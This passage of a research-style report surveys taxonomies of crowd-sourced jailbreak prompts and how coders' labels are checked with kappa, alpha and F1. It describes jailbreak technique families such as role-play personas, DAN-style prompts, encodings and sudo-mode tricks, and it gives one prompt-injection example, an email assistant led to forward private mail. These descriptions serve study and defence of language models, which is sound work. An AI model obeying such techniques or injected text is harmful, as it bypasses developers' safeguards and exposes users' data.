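# Taxonomies of crowd-sourced jailbreak prompts and how their classifications are validated

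## Jailbreak prompts shared by users and the ways they can be classified

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a language model give a response its safeguards should prevent. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse certain requests, like those for help with a weapon or a scam, and often add filters that check prompts and responses. Users have looked for wordings that get around the refusals since the early days of these chatbots, and they share the ones that work. Researchers now collect these prompts by the thousand and sort them into categories to make sense of them.

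A taxonomy is a set of defined categories, often in a hierarchy, with rules for placing items in them. Many taxonomies of jailbreak prompts sort by technique, the way a prompt tries to get past the safeguards, such as presenting the exchange as fiction or writing the request in code. Others sort by hazard, the kind of harmful content or outcome the prompt seeks. Technique and hazard are two dimensions, or independent questions that a coder (the person or model assigning the categories) answers about every prompt.

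No taxonomy has become the standard. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) counted more than a dozen across research on jailbreaks and the related problem of prompt injection. They also surveyed more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found that none had a standardized set of attack categories. A claim such as "role-play is the most common technique" therefore depends on which definition of role-play the coders used, which prompts they classified, and whether anyone checked their work.

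### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Most applications built on a language model start with a system prompt, a block of instructions from the developer that the user normally does not see. The model receives these instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, for example by hiding a line in a web page that tells an email assistant to forward private messages. The user is the victim of such an attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker.

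Standards bodies distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections in different ways. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report for the US standards agency NIST, defines a "direct prompting attack" as any attack that a system's primary user makes by sending it queries. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to circumvent restrictions on the model's output. A prompt injection is an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. One text can meet both definitions. In the report's example, an attacker injects a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt.

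OWASP's *LLM01*, the 2023 entry on prompt injection in the software-security foundation's list of security risks, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. By 2025, SC Media reported, OWASP had widened its definition of prompt injection to any user prompt that alters a model's behavior or output in unintended ways. Under that definition, every jailbreak is a prompt injection. The latest edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published in August, maps its risks to NIST's framework, among others, so practitioners are likely to encounter both OWASP's and NIST's terms.

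Damianakis and Psounis reject both the view that jailbreaks and prompt injections are the same and the view that one is a type of the other. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's own safety training to get content the model learned to refuse, and an injection by its method, which is to override someone's trusted instructions. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but breaks no safety rule. A role-play trick sent to a model with no system prompt may be a jailbreak, but it has no trusted instructions to override. This seems the cleanest of the accounts, though the two categories still overlap. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models*, complain that surveys which divide attacks into jailbreaks and injections cover the same material twice.

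The prompts included in a collection also depend on the definition used. Damianakis and Psounis exclude benchmarks that consist only of harmful requests with no system instructions to override. They include attacks that make a translation tool write code, which a jailbreak researcher would have no reason to collect.

### Where the prompts come from

Members of the public write crowd-sourced jailbreak prompts, and researchers or companies collect them from forums and chat servers, logs of real conversations, competitions, or bug-bounty reports. The mix of attacks differs by type of source.

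The best-known forum collection is JailbreakHub. Xia and colleagues describe it as the largest set of jailbreaks found in the wild, with over 10,000 prompts from online communities, from which its creators selected 1,405. Later researchers often reuse it. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) combines its 1,405 jailbreaks with 13,735 other prompts from the same source, so only about one prompt in eleven was a jailbreak. It also adds 78 jailbreaks from another early collection. People post what they think others can use, so forums favor prompts that worked at least once and can be combined with any question. According to *SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025), most existing resources over-represent early single-message attacks in the style of DAN ("Do Anything Now", a persona supposedly free of rules). The survey also notes that public collections rarely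 record what the attacker knew about the system or what the attack cost.

Some chatbot services publish logs of real conversations with their users. These logs should contain much that nobody would bother to post, including failed attempts and one-off requests. But the users of these services may differ from users elsewhere, and those who know about the logging may hold back. Jailbreaks are also scattered among ordinary chats, so someone has to find them first, and a search for wording used in known jailbreaks will mostly find attacks of the same kinds.

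Competitions are now far larger than the forum collections. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI-testing company Gray Swan, lists 19 public challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models tested. In the November 2026 challenge alone, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model's safeguards at all, and 157,308 attempts succeeded, or 2.8%. Damianakis and Psounis found a similar rate in two earlier prompt injection competitions, where about 2% of the distinct submissions reached their objective.

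A collection of all submissions consists mostly of failed attempts, while one limited to successes reflects the habits of a minority of participants. The successes probably also lean towards attacks on the weakest models, since break rates in the November challenge ranged from 0.3% per attempt for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. Where the organizers also set the targets, the entries are good evidence of the techniques people use, but not of the harms they would seek on their own.

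Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses, are even more selective. A reported jailbreak has to work, and usually has to be new and serious enough to qualify for payment. The reports over-represent skilled attackers and the kinds of weaknesses the company has chosen to pay for, and many stay confidential.

Some researchers merge prompts from many sources. Hong and colleagues released JailbreakDB, with 445,752 unique jailbreak entries from 14 sources, each pairing a system prompt with a user prompt. Damianakis and Psounis assembled PICorpus, with 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty datasets. The totals are close, but PICorpus counts injections rather than jailbreaks and includes texts that algorithms generated. Neither total estimates how many jailbreak prompts the public has written. Merging also keeps the biases of the sources, weighted by how much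 each source contributed.

### What every scheme has to decide

Coders must first decide whether one item is a sentence, a whole prompt, a reusable template or an entire conversation. Many forum prompts are templates with an empty slot for the question. If a hundred people fill the same slot differently, counting prompts gives a hundred items, while counting templates gives one. Damianakis and Psounis remove exact duplicates and, where the text allows it, separate the template from its payload, the words that state the actual request. Their labeling procedure also records the words in the prompt that justify each label, so a checker can see whether the label is based on one sentence or the whole text.

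Attacks spread over several messages, called multi-turn attacks, are harder to classify than single prompts. The opening messages can look harmless, so a coder who reads them one at a time may find nothing to label. Hong and colleagues count multi-turn manipulation as an attack technique, whereas Damianakis and Psounis label each turn separately and treat the sequence as part of the delivery, which their taxonomy doesn't cover.

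Damianakis and Psounis list earlier schemes that sorted attacks by the attacker's access to the model, how the attacker generated the text, the route it took into the system, the stage of a larger operation, or the failure in training that lets the attack through. Some of these dimensions do little to distinguish crowd-sourced prompts from one another. For example, Hong and colleagues first divide attacks into black-box ones, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box ones, where the attacker can inspect the model's internals. Nearly all prompts from forums or chat logs would be classified as black-box.

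The failure in training is more informative. Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses behind attacks that people write by hand:

- Competing objectives: the model's abilities pull against its safety goals. It has learned to follow instructions, and an attacker gives it instructions, such as a role to play, that conflict with refusing.
- Mismatched generalization: the input lies outside what safety training covered but within what the model can understand. A request in an unusual encoding is an example.

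Jailbreak prompts can be classified by the technique used in the text or by the weakness they exploit in the model. Several techniques can exploit the same weakness. A coder can often identify the technique by reading the prompt but has to infer the weakness from a theory of why models fail, so the accuracy of weakness labels depends on that theory. Prompts can also be classified by severity, meaning how much damage a successful prompt could do, which some schemes score on several scales.

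Categories may form a flat list or a hierarchy. Hong and colleagues describe one earlier survey as having seven flat "types". *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also has seven top-level groups, but they are families in a three-level hierarchy. With a hierarchy, two coders can agree that a prompt belongs to the encoding family even if they disagree about the exact encoding, and new variants can be added without changing the top level. However, a hierarchy also has more category boundaries to define.

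The last decision is how many labels an item may have. A single-label scheme allows one category per prompt on a dimension, and a multi-label scheme allows several. Whether the categories themselves overlap is a separate question. Damianakis and Psounis define six disjoint classes, each tied to a different way of subverting the model, but still expect one attack to have several labels, because an attacker can combine these methods in one text. Hong and colleagues say that the boundaries between their basic tactics can be fluid. The taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, gives each attack one category.

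### Why technique and hazard stay apart

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call hazards and attacks "complementary and orthogonal". They chose 24 plain harmful requests for each of eleven hazards, 264 in all, and transformed them with known jailbreak techniques. The same role-play technique can be applied to a request about weapons or one about defamation, and a request about weapons can use role-play, an encoding or another technique. Vassilev and colleagues similarly point out that different kinds of misuse often share techniques for circumventing restrictions, so one can classify the techniques without saying which misuse the developer wants to prevent.

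A taxonomy that lists techniques such as "role-play" alongside topics such as "fraud" has no single correct category for a role-play prompt about fraud, so two careful coders could agree on what the prompt says and still classify it differently.

Technique and hazard are independent by definition, but they may still be correlated in the data. Benchmark designers can pair every technique with every hazard, whereas forum users choose their own pairings, and those seeking sexual content probably use the techniques at different rates than those seeking malware. Researchers can check this only if they code each prompt for both technique and hazard.

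### One prompt coded on three dimensions

In an invented example, a user asks the model to play an unscrupulous retired swindler in a story. The user then asks the character, in an encoding that a person could not read at a glance, for a message that would trick bank customers into giving up their passwords.

| Dimension | Question for the coder | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | How does the prompt try to get past the safeguards? | Role-play; encoding |
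| Hazard | What harm does it seek? | Fraud |
| Model weakness | Why might it work? | Competing objectives; mismatched generalization |

A scheme that allows only one label per prompt cannot record both the purpose of the attack ("fraud") and its method ("role-play"). A scheme that allows one label on each of the three dimensions can record both, but it still has to omit either the persona or the encoding. If the encoding is what got the prompt past the input filter, a developer who sees only the label "role-play" may train the model to resist fictional swindlers without fixing the filter.

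The loss also distorts totals. Imagine 100 prompts: 40 use only role-play, 30 use only encoding, and 30 use both.

| Rule | Role-play | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels allowed | 70 | 60 |
| One label, role-play takes priority | 70 | 30 |
| One label, encoding takes priority | 40 | 60 |

In the same set of prompts, role-play is more than twice as common as encoding under one priority rule and less common than encoding under the other. Without a priority rule, coders will split on the 30 prompts that use both techniques, and their measured agreement will drop even if every coder noticed both. Damianakis and Psounis labeled thousands of records and found that attacks usually combine several techniques.

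Whether to give each prompt one label or several depends on what the labels are for. With single labels, the category shares add up to 100%, and a report can give a success rate for each category without counting any prompt twice. With multiple labels, coders must decide how many are enough, including whether a passing mention of a character counts as role-play.

### What the classifications are for

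One use of a taxonomy is to choose test prompts. No benchmark can include every variant of every jailbreak, so Maple and colleagues aim to cover the categories of their taxonomy with representative attacks. A single label per attack is often enough here, because the benchmark's designers control what goes into each one. But if the taxonomy lacks a category for some kind of attack, the benchmark never tests it, and the omission does not show in the score.

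Classifications can also be used to report where defenses fail. Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template attacks, along with attacks that wrap a request in a special format or schema, had the highest average success rates. When they sorted results from the same experiment by hazard, unsafe responses had increased most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Developers can use these findings to decide which manipulations to train against and which subjects need closer guarding.

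Researchers also use labeled prompts to build detectors, which flag a jailbreak before the model answers it. A basic detector needs only two labels, jailbreak or not, but finer labels show which kinds of jailbreak it misses. The researchers who reused the JailbreakHub prompts to study novel jailbreaks had to extend an earlier set of categories when they labeled newer attacks. A detector trained only on early personas may score well on a test set full of them, but that score is weak evidence of how well it detects other jailbreaks.

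Companies that receive jailbreak reports from outside have to decide what to fix first. Classifying a report by technique may help them choose which team should look at it, and classifying it by hazard gives them some idea of the stakes. Neither classification shows how often the prompt works or whether a novice could use it, so companies need to judge severity separately when they rank reports.

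## How agreement between coders and accuracy are measured

Researchers who publish a taxonomy usually report one or two figures to show that readers can trust the labels, most commonly accuracy and kappa. Accuracy is the share of labels that match a set of reference labels, while kappa measures agreement between coders, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Both can be high even when the categories are poor.

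### Reliability, accuracy and validity

Reliability is the extent to which coders who work separately give the same prompt the same label. Accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference label, which researchers treat as correct and usually take from experts or a consensus. Validity is the extent to which the categories mark real differences between attacks. The terms vary between fields. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, a medical statistics paper, gives "validity" as a name for agreement with a gold standard, which is accuracy as defined here.

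Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, uses two thermometers to show that consistent measurements can be inaccurate. One repeats its readings to within 0.1°C and the other to within 0.4°C, so the first is more reliable. But if the maker had printed its scale two degrees too high, it would be just as consistent and always wrong. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, make the same point about coders. If coders disagree, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data, so validity requires reliability. Agreement does not guarantee validity, though, because two coders can share a prejudice.

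Coders could agree on every prompt, and a classifier could match the reference labels perfectly, even if a taxonomy's categories explained almost nothing about how jailbreaks work. This could happen if the taxonomy sorted prompts into those above and below 200 words. More realistically, coders might consistently apply a "role-play" category that covers both personas free of rules and requests for dialogue in a novel. If a model trained to resist the personas still complied with the requests for dialogue, the category would combine two attacks that developers need to tell apart. Tests of validity therefore have to use evidence other than the labels, such as whether success rates differ between categories or whether a defense built on some members of a category works on the rest.

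Accuracy also depends on the assumption that each item has one true label. Projects usually make this assumption by treating differences between coders as noise, but Plank (2022) questions it in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Prompts that combine techniques do not fit this assumption, so a defensible answer can count as an error under a single-label scheme.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

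Percent agreement is the number of prompts to which two coders gave the same category, divided by the number they both coded. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies. Two coders who choose at random between two equally likely categories will agree half the time, and with three categories a third of the time. Chance agreement is higher when some categories are more common than others. In an example that Artstein and Poesio repeat, 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other, so coders who assign labels at random in those proportions agree on 90.5% of items.

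Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each category, the share of prompts that coder A put there is multiplied by the share that coder B put there, and Pₑ is the sum of these products. The numerator of kappa is the agreement beyond chance that the coders reached, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

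Take two coders who sort 100 prompts into role-play or other.

| | B: role-play | B: other |
|---|---|---|
| A: role-play | 80 | 8 |
| A: other | 7 | 5 |

The two coders agreed on 85 of the 100 prompts. Coder A labeled 88 prompts "role-play" and coder B labeled 87, so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13, or 0.7812. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31.

Now suppose the same coders sort a more balanced set.

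| | B: role-play | B: other |
|---|---|---|
| A: role-play | 43 | 8 |
| A: other | 7 | 42 |

They again agree on 85 prompts. But chance agreement is now 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

The difference comes from the "other" prompts. In the first set, at least one coder chose "other" for 20 prompts, and both chose it for only five. In the second set, at least one chose it for 57 prompts, and both chose it for 42. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting agreement for each category separately. Agreement for a category is twice the number of prompts both coders put in it, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the disagreements. In the first set this gives 0.91 for role-play and 0.40 for "other", while in the second both figures are about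 0.85.

Kowalska and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Two veterinary specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 (88%), but nearly every dog passed and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the counts to make passes and fails about equal but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

### Why role-play-heavy collections give low kappas

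If most prompts in a collection use role-play, two coders can agree on most of them by choosing "role-play" nearly every time. Chance agreement is then high, and kappa depends largely on the few prompts of other kinds. Forum collections are likely to have this problem, since public resources over-represent DAN-style personas. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots scenarios in which the effect becomes evident once the more common category exceeds about 60% of items.

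Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is flawed because it gives low values when one category dominates. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) summarize the dispute in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*. Kilem Gwet objects that the formula estimates chance agreement from all the labels, as if coders had assigned them all at random. Others reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items are nearly all alike. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values because reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and when one category dominates, only the rare ones test that ability.

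For taxonomies of attacks, Artstein and Poesio seem to be right. A new kind of jailbreak is rare when it first appears, and a developer would want to know if coders cannot recognize it. Still, a low kappa in a lopsided collection does not mean most labels are wrong. Some researchers report an adjusted kappa, 2Pₒ − 1, which removes the effect of lopsided categories. It is 0.70 for both sets of 100 prompts, so it does not reflect the poor agreement on "other" in the first. Kowalska and colleagues treat it as an aid to interpreting kappa, not a replacement.

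### More coders and more labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the method to three or more coders. For each prompt, it takes the proportion of pairs of coders who agree:

Pᵢ = Σ x(x − 1) / J(J − 1)

J is the number of coders, x is the number who chose a given category, and the sum runs over all categories. If two of three coders label a prompt role-play and the third labels it encoding, Pᵢ for that prompt is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2), or one third. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all prompts. Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all labels. The kappa formula stays the same.

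Cohen's kappa uses each coder's own category rates, whereas Fleiss' kappa pools them. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooled rates when the question is whether other coders could reproduce the labels. The difference is usually small, and both methods give 0.31 for the first set of 100 prompts.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels, and researchers can decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a five-point severity scale, for example, scores of 4 and 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa allows the same weighting for two coders. When all disagreements count equally, alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa.

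The standard forms of Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa require one category per prompt. For multi-label coding, a simple alternative is set overlap, the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that at least one chose. If one coder labels a prompt "role-play" and "encoding" and the other labels it only "role-play", the overlap is 1/2, whereas requiring identical sets would give a score of 0. Moons and Vandervieren describe a way to correct overlap for chance using the kappa formula. Pₒ is the average overlap between coders on the same prompt, and Pₑ is the average overlap between label sets paired without regard to prompt.

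Overlap has no value when neither coder assigns a label, since the calculation would divide zero by zero. Moons and Vandervieren instead treat each category as a separate yes-or-no decision, compute Pₒ and Pₑ for each, and pool them:

κ = Σ(Pₒ − Pₑ) / Σ(1 − Pₑ)

Moons and Vandervieren's measure also handles hierarchies, by counting a subcategory only for coders who chose its parent. But it counts two coders both leaving out a label as just as much agreement as both assigning it, and Moons and Vandervieren advise users to consider whether that suits their case. Artstein and Poesio warn that different ways of measuring the distance between sets of labels give different alphas for the same data, so a multi-label agreement figure means little unless the researchers say how they calculated it.

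### How high is high enough

The most widely used verbal scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch, who published it in 1977.

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Researchers who study language data often follow a stricter convention from Klaus Krippendorff, under which values above 0.8 are good and those between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio report that he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". The kappa of 0.70 for the balanced set therefore supports only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's convention, though it counts as "substantial" on the more lenient scale.

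Moons and Vandervieren object that Landis and Koch based their cut-offs on personal experience, without supporting evidence. The scale also does not account for the number of items, categories or coders. In one of their examples, three teachers marked six answers and reached a kappa of 0.69, which counts as "substantial" on the scale. When Moons and Vandervieren recalculated kappa on 10,000 random resamples of the answers, they could be 95% confident only that agreement was at least "fair".

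The example of 100 prompts has a similar problem. By the usual large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval for the first kappa runs from about 0.05 to 0.58, which covers slight to moderate agreement. The interval for the balanced set runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. Readers learn more from a confidence interval and the full table of counts than from labels such as "slight" or "moderate".

### Precision, recall and the two kinds of F1

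When researchers have reference labels, they can compute separate scores for each category. Precision is the share of the prompts a coder put in the category that belong there. Recall is the share of the prompts belonging there that the coder found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, so a category with five prompts counts as much as one with 500. Micro-averaged F1 is a single score calculated from the total numbers of correct, false and missed labels across all categories, so common categories affect it most. If every prompt has exactly one label, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy.

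Imagine that a model sorts 100 prompts, of which 85 are role-play, ten encoding and five persuasion.

| Category | Prompts | Found | Wrongly included | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 85 | 84 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Encoding | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Persuasion | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Accuracy and micro-averaged F1 are both 0.89, but macro-averaged F1 is 0.60. The model missed ten of the 15 prompts that were not role-play, which the accuracy figure does not show. A model that put every prompt under role-play would still be 85% accurate.

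*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between accuracy and macro-averaged F1. The study tested four models on sorting web attack payloads into five attack types or "benign". These payloads are strings that attackers send to websites, for example to make a server run a command or reveal a file. In the main dataset, the six classes were about equal in size, and the two measures differed by no more than 0.002. A second dataset had 47 examples of the most common type and only five of the rarest, and macro-averaged F1 was about 0.02 to 0.03 below accuracy. Macro-averaged F1 can itself be unstable when a category is very small, because with five examples a single mistake changes recall for that category by 20 percentage points.

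### Does human agreement cap accuracy?

A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which human experts agree with each other, although researchers often say it cannot. If two experts agree on only 80% of prompts, for example, a model can still score above 80%.

If two coders each label 90% of prompts correctly in a two-category scheme, and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of prompts and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect coder would match either of them on 90%, and would match a majority vote of three such coders on about 97%. Errors in the reference labels therefore limit the measured accuracy of even a perfect coder, but that limit can be well above the rate at which two coders agree. If the coders tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often, but their labels are no more accurate.

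Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulation to test whether agreement between coders limits model performance in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They trained a simple model on labels from two noisy simulated coders, then compared it with both on new items. The average F1 was 0.58 between the coders and 0.67 between the model and the coders. The model had learned the tendency the coders shared and always chose the likelier label, without their random lapses. Richie and colleagues then varied the noise, the coders' individual leanings and how much relevant information the model lacked. The model beat human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Most of the exceptions came when it lacked information that the coders used and its own predictions were noisy. They also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems with scores above human agreement.

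Recent studies with human coders fit this account. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) had four people and a model judge score 168 images. The average weighted kappa between pairs of humans was 0.53, but the model's kappa with the human majority was 0.73, higher than between any two humans. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of people rating spoken language, but about 0.6 between a single rater and the consensus of 80 raters. Agreement between pairs therefore understates how well even one human can match a good reference.

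A model that beats human agreement is not necessarily better than the humans at finding the right label. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes measurable agreement between coders from accuracy against the true label, which nobody observes. If researchers use the same labels to estimate the ceiling and score the model, they can also fit the ceiling to the noise in those labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by using one group of coders to estimate the ceiling and another to score the model. Researchers using this procedure treat a model that still appears to beat the ceiling by a clear margin as a sign of an error, such as leaked test labels, rather than superhuman performance.

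Low agreement between coders applying a jailbreak taxonomy usually means that the reference labels contain errors or that the categories are unclear. Either problem makes an accuracy figure harder to interpret.

### What adjudication does

Adjudication means settling disagreements between coders, by discussion or by a senior coder's decision. It often improves the final labels, since a coder may have missed a line or misread a rule, but the coders' labels are then no longer independent. If the two coders in the first example settled their 15 disagreements by discussion, agreement would rise to 100% and kappa to 1. But the codebook, which contains the written definitions, boundary rules and examples that coders follow, would be no clearer, and a new pair of coders might still reach a kappa of 0.31.

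Artstein and Poesio summarize Krippendorff's conditions for a fair test of agreement. Three or more coders, chosen by stated criteria, should work separately, following written instructions that do not change. Discussing cases, deciding by majority vote and adding rules along the way make the results unusable for testing agreement. So does relying on long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know what the researchers are looking for.

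In Sun and colleagues' study, three security specialists scored explanations of what each payload was meant to do and rated its severity.

| Stage | Explanations | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| First round, coded separately | 0.22–0.41 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Recoded with clearer scoring rules | 0.53–0.65 | – |
| After feedback and discussion | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| Check of 200 items by a fourth expert | 0.85 | 0.82 |

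All the figures are weighted kappas except 0.85, which is an intraclass correlation, a related measure for numerical scores. Sun and colleagues say that the values of 0.93 to 0.97 measure only convergence, and they rely on the fourth expert's check as their main evidence of reliability. The increase from the first row to the second suggests that clearer rules helped before the specialists had discussed their answers. Reporting only the 0.97 would hide the initial agreement, which was as low as 0.22.

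Sun and colleagues' technique labels are less well validated. Nobody independently coded the attack types or the obfuscation techniques (ways of disguising a payload) a second time in the main dataset, and the paper marks agreement for both as "not collected". Sun and colleagues report that the models fully identified the obfuscation techniques in only 49% to 59% of disguised payloads. Without a second set of labels, readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from the models' errors and how much from doubtful reference labels.

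In the second dataset, two experts coding separately agreed perfectly on attack type, but their kappas on the simpler question of whether a web payload was obfuscated were only 0.40 and 0.61 in two batches. Kappa was 1.00 after adjudication. The low initial agreement gives some reason for concern, because coders of jailbreak prompts face a similar question when they decide whether odd formatting is a technique or just the way someone writes.

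### Reference labels written by a taxonomy's authors

The people who design a taxonomy often write its reference labels too. They then give a model their definitions, compare its answers with their own and report the accuracy. A high score shows that the model can apply the definitions as the designers do, but not that outsiders would read them the same way. If the designers have misunderstood an attack, a model that repeats their mistake will score well.

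In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labeled 330 responses by whether the attack succeeded, not by which technique it used. They counted an attack as successful if the response was a complete, clear and relevant answer to the harmful question. They then built a tool to apply this criterion, and it matched their labels on 321 of the 330 responses (97.27%). The rival methods they surveyed were designed around other criteria, such as whether the model refused or how harmful its answer was, so some of the accuracy gap between JailMeter and its rivals may reflect different definitions of success. The 97% accuracy is good evidence that the tool follows Huang and colleagues' criterion, but weaker evidence that other researchers should adopt it.

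A stronger design uses outside coders, a frozen codebook and unseen prompts. Coders who did not help develop the taxonomy must rely only on the written rules, so their agreement tests those rules. Freezing the codebook prevents the authors from adding rules to fit difficult test prompts. If the authors did not consult the test prompts while writing the categories, they cannot have fitted the categories to them. The coders should finish before they see one another's labels or a model's suggestions. The same condition matters when experts audit labels assigned by a model. Researchers can then calculate agreement, adjudicate the differences and score the model against the adjudicated labels.

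The sample also has to contain enough prompts from rare categories. Krippendorff recommends that each category be common enough to produce at least five chance agreements. If two coders each use a category for 5% of prompts, they will both choose it by chance for roughly 0.25% of them, so five chance agreements would take about 2,000 randomly chosen prompts. Researchers can instead add extra prompts from rare categories, but they have to reweight the results before describing the whole collection.

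Forum prompts that share a template are not independent cases, and treating them as independent makes an agreement figure look more precise than it is. Kowalska and colleagues give the same warning about the two eyes of one dog. If coders agree on one prompt from a template, they will probably agree on the rest, so a test of the codebook should draw on many different templates. Later attacks are a harder test still, because they may use methods that nobody had in mind when the categories were written.

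## Schemes coded by hand from forum prompts, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, researchers sorting jailbreak prompts from forums had few earlier categories to borrow. Most wrote their own while reading the prompts, then used them to label the same prompts. Later researchers still reuse parts of four such schemes from 2023 and 2024. Only one of the four came with a figure for how often coders agreed on the categories.

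### Ten patterns from one website

For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 prompts between February and April 2023 from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT. They treated each prompt as a template to combine with any question, so their labels describe the text around the question rather than the harm requested.

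Three of the authors classified the prompts independently by open coding, a method in which researchers develop categories from the material as they read it. They did not start from nothing, since they took their first eight categories from the Learn Prompting website. After one round they compared labels, discussed their differences and looked for improvements. They then merged some categories, added others, classified the prompts again and reached a consensus. The final scheme has ten patterns in three groups:

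- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but still asks for an answer to the question. Its patterns are character role play, assumed responsibility and research experiment.
- Attention shifting also changes the apparent task, for example from answering a question to continuing a story. Its patterns are text continuation, logical reasoning, program execution and translation.
- Privilege escalation tries to make the model drop its restrictions outright. Its patterns are superior model, sudo mode (after a command that gives a computer user administrator rights) and simulate jailbreaking.

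A prompt could have several patterns. Liu and colleagues found pretending in 97.44% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 17.96% and attention shifting in 6.41%. They show how the prompts were distributed over the ten patterns only in a diagram, but a reader can work out the counts from their test results. These results are consistent with 25 attempts per prompt on each prohibited topic, so a pattern with 1,750 attempts on one topic must have had 70 prompts.

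| Pattern | Group | Prompts | Share of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Pretending | 70 | 89.7% |
| Assumed responsibility | Pretending | 62 | 79.5% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 10 | 12.8% |
| Text continuation | Attention shifting | 3 | 3.8% |
| Research experiment | Pretending | 2 | 2.6% |
| Logical reasoning | Attention shifting | 2 | 2.6% |
| Program execution | Attention shifting | 2 | 2.6% |
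| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 2 | 2.6% |
| Simulate jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 2 | 2.6% |
| Translation | Attention shifting | 1 | 1.3% |

The counts add up to 156, or two patterns per prompt on average. Character role play appears in 70 of the 78 prompts and assumed responsibility in 62, so at least 54 prompts have both. These two patterns therefore do little to distinguish one prompt from another. Six of the other eight patterns apply to only one or two prompts each.

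Liu and colleagues reported no agreement statistic. A kappa for the pretending group would have been hard to interpret because the label fits nearly every prompt.

The test results give only thin evidence of validity. Liu and colleagues combined each prompt with five questions on each of eight topics that OpenAI's policies prohibited. Average success ranged from 69.0% for program execution to 93.5% for simulate jailbreaking. On two of the topics, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, ChatGPT answered every question even without a jailbreak. Without those topics, the two averages fall to 58.7% and 91.3%, and the gap between them widens. But each of these two patterns had only two prompts, so the gap may come from the wording of those four prompts. The two patterns with many prompts had almost identical success rates, 87.4% and 88.1%, as expected, since they share most of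 their prompts.

### Five categories and a kappa of 0.873

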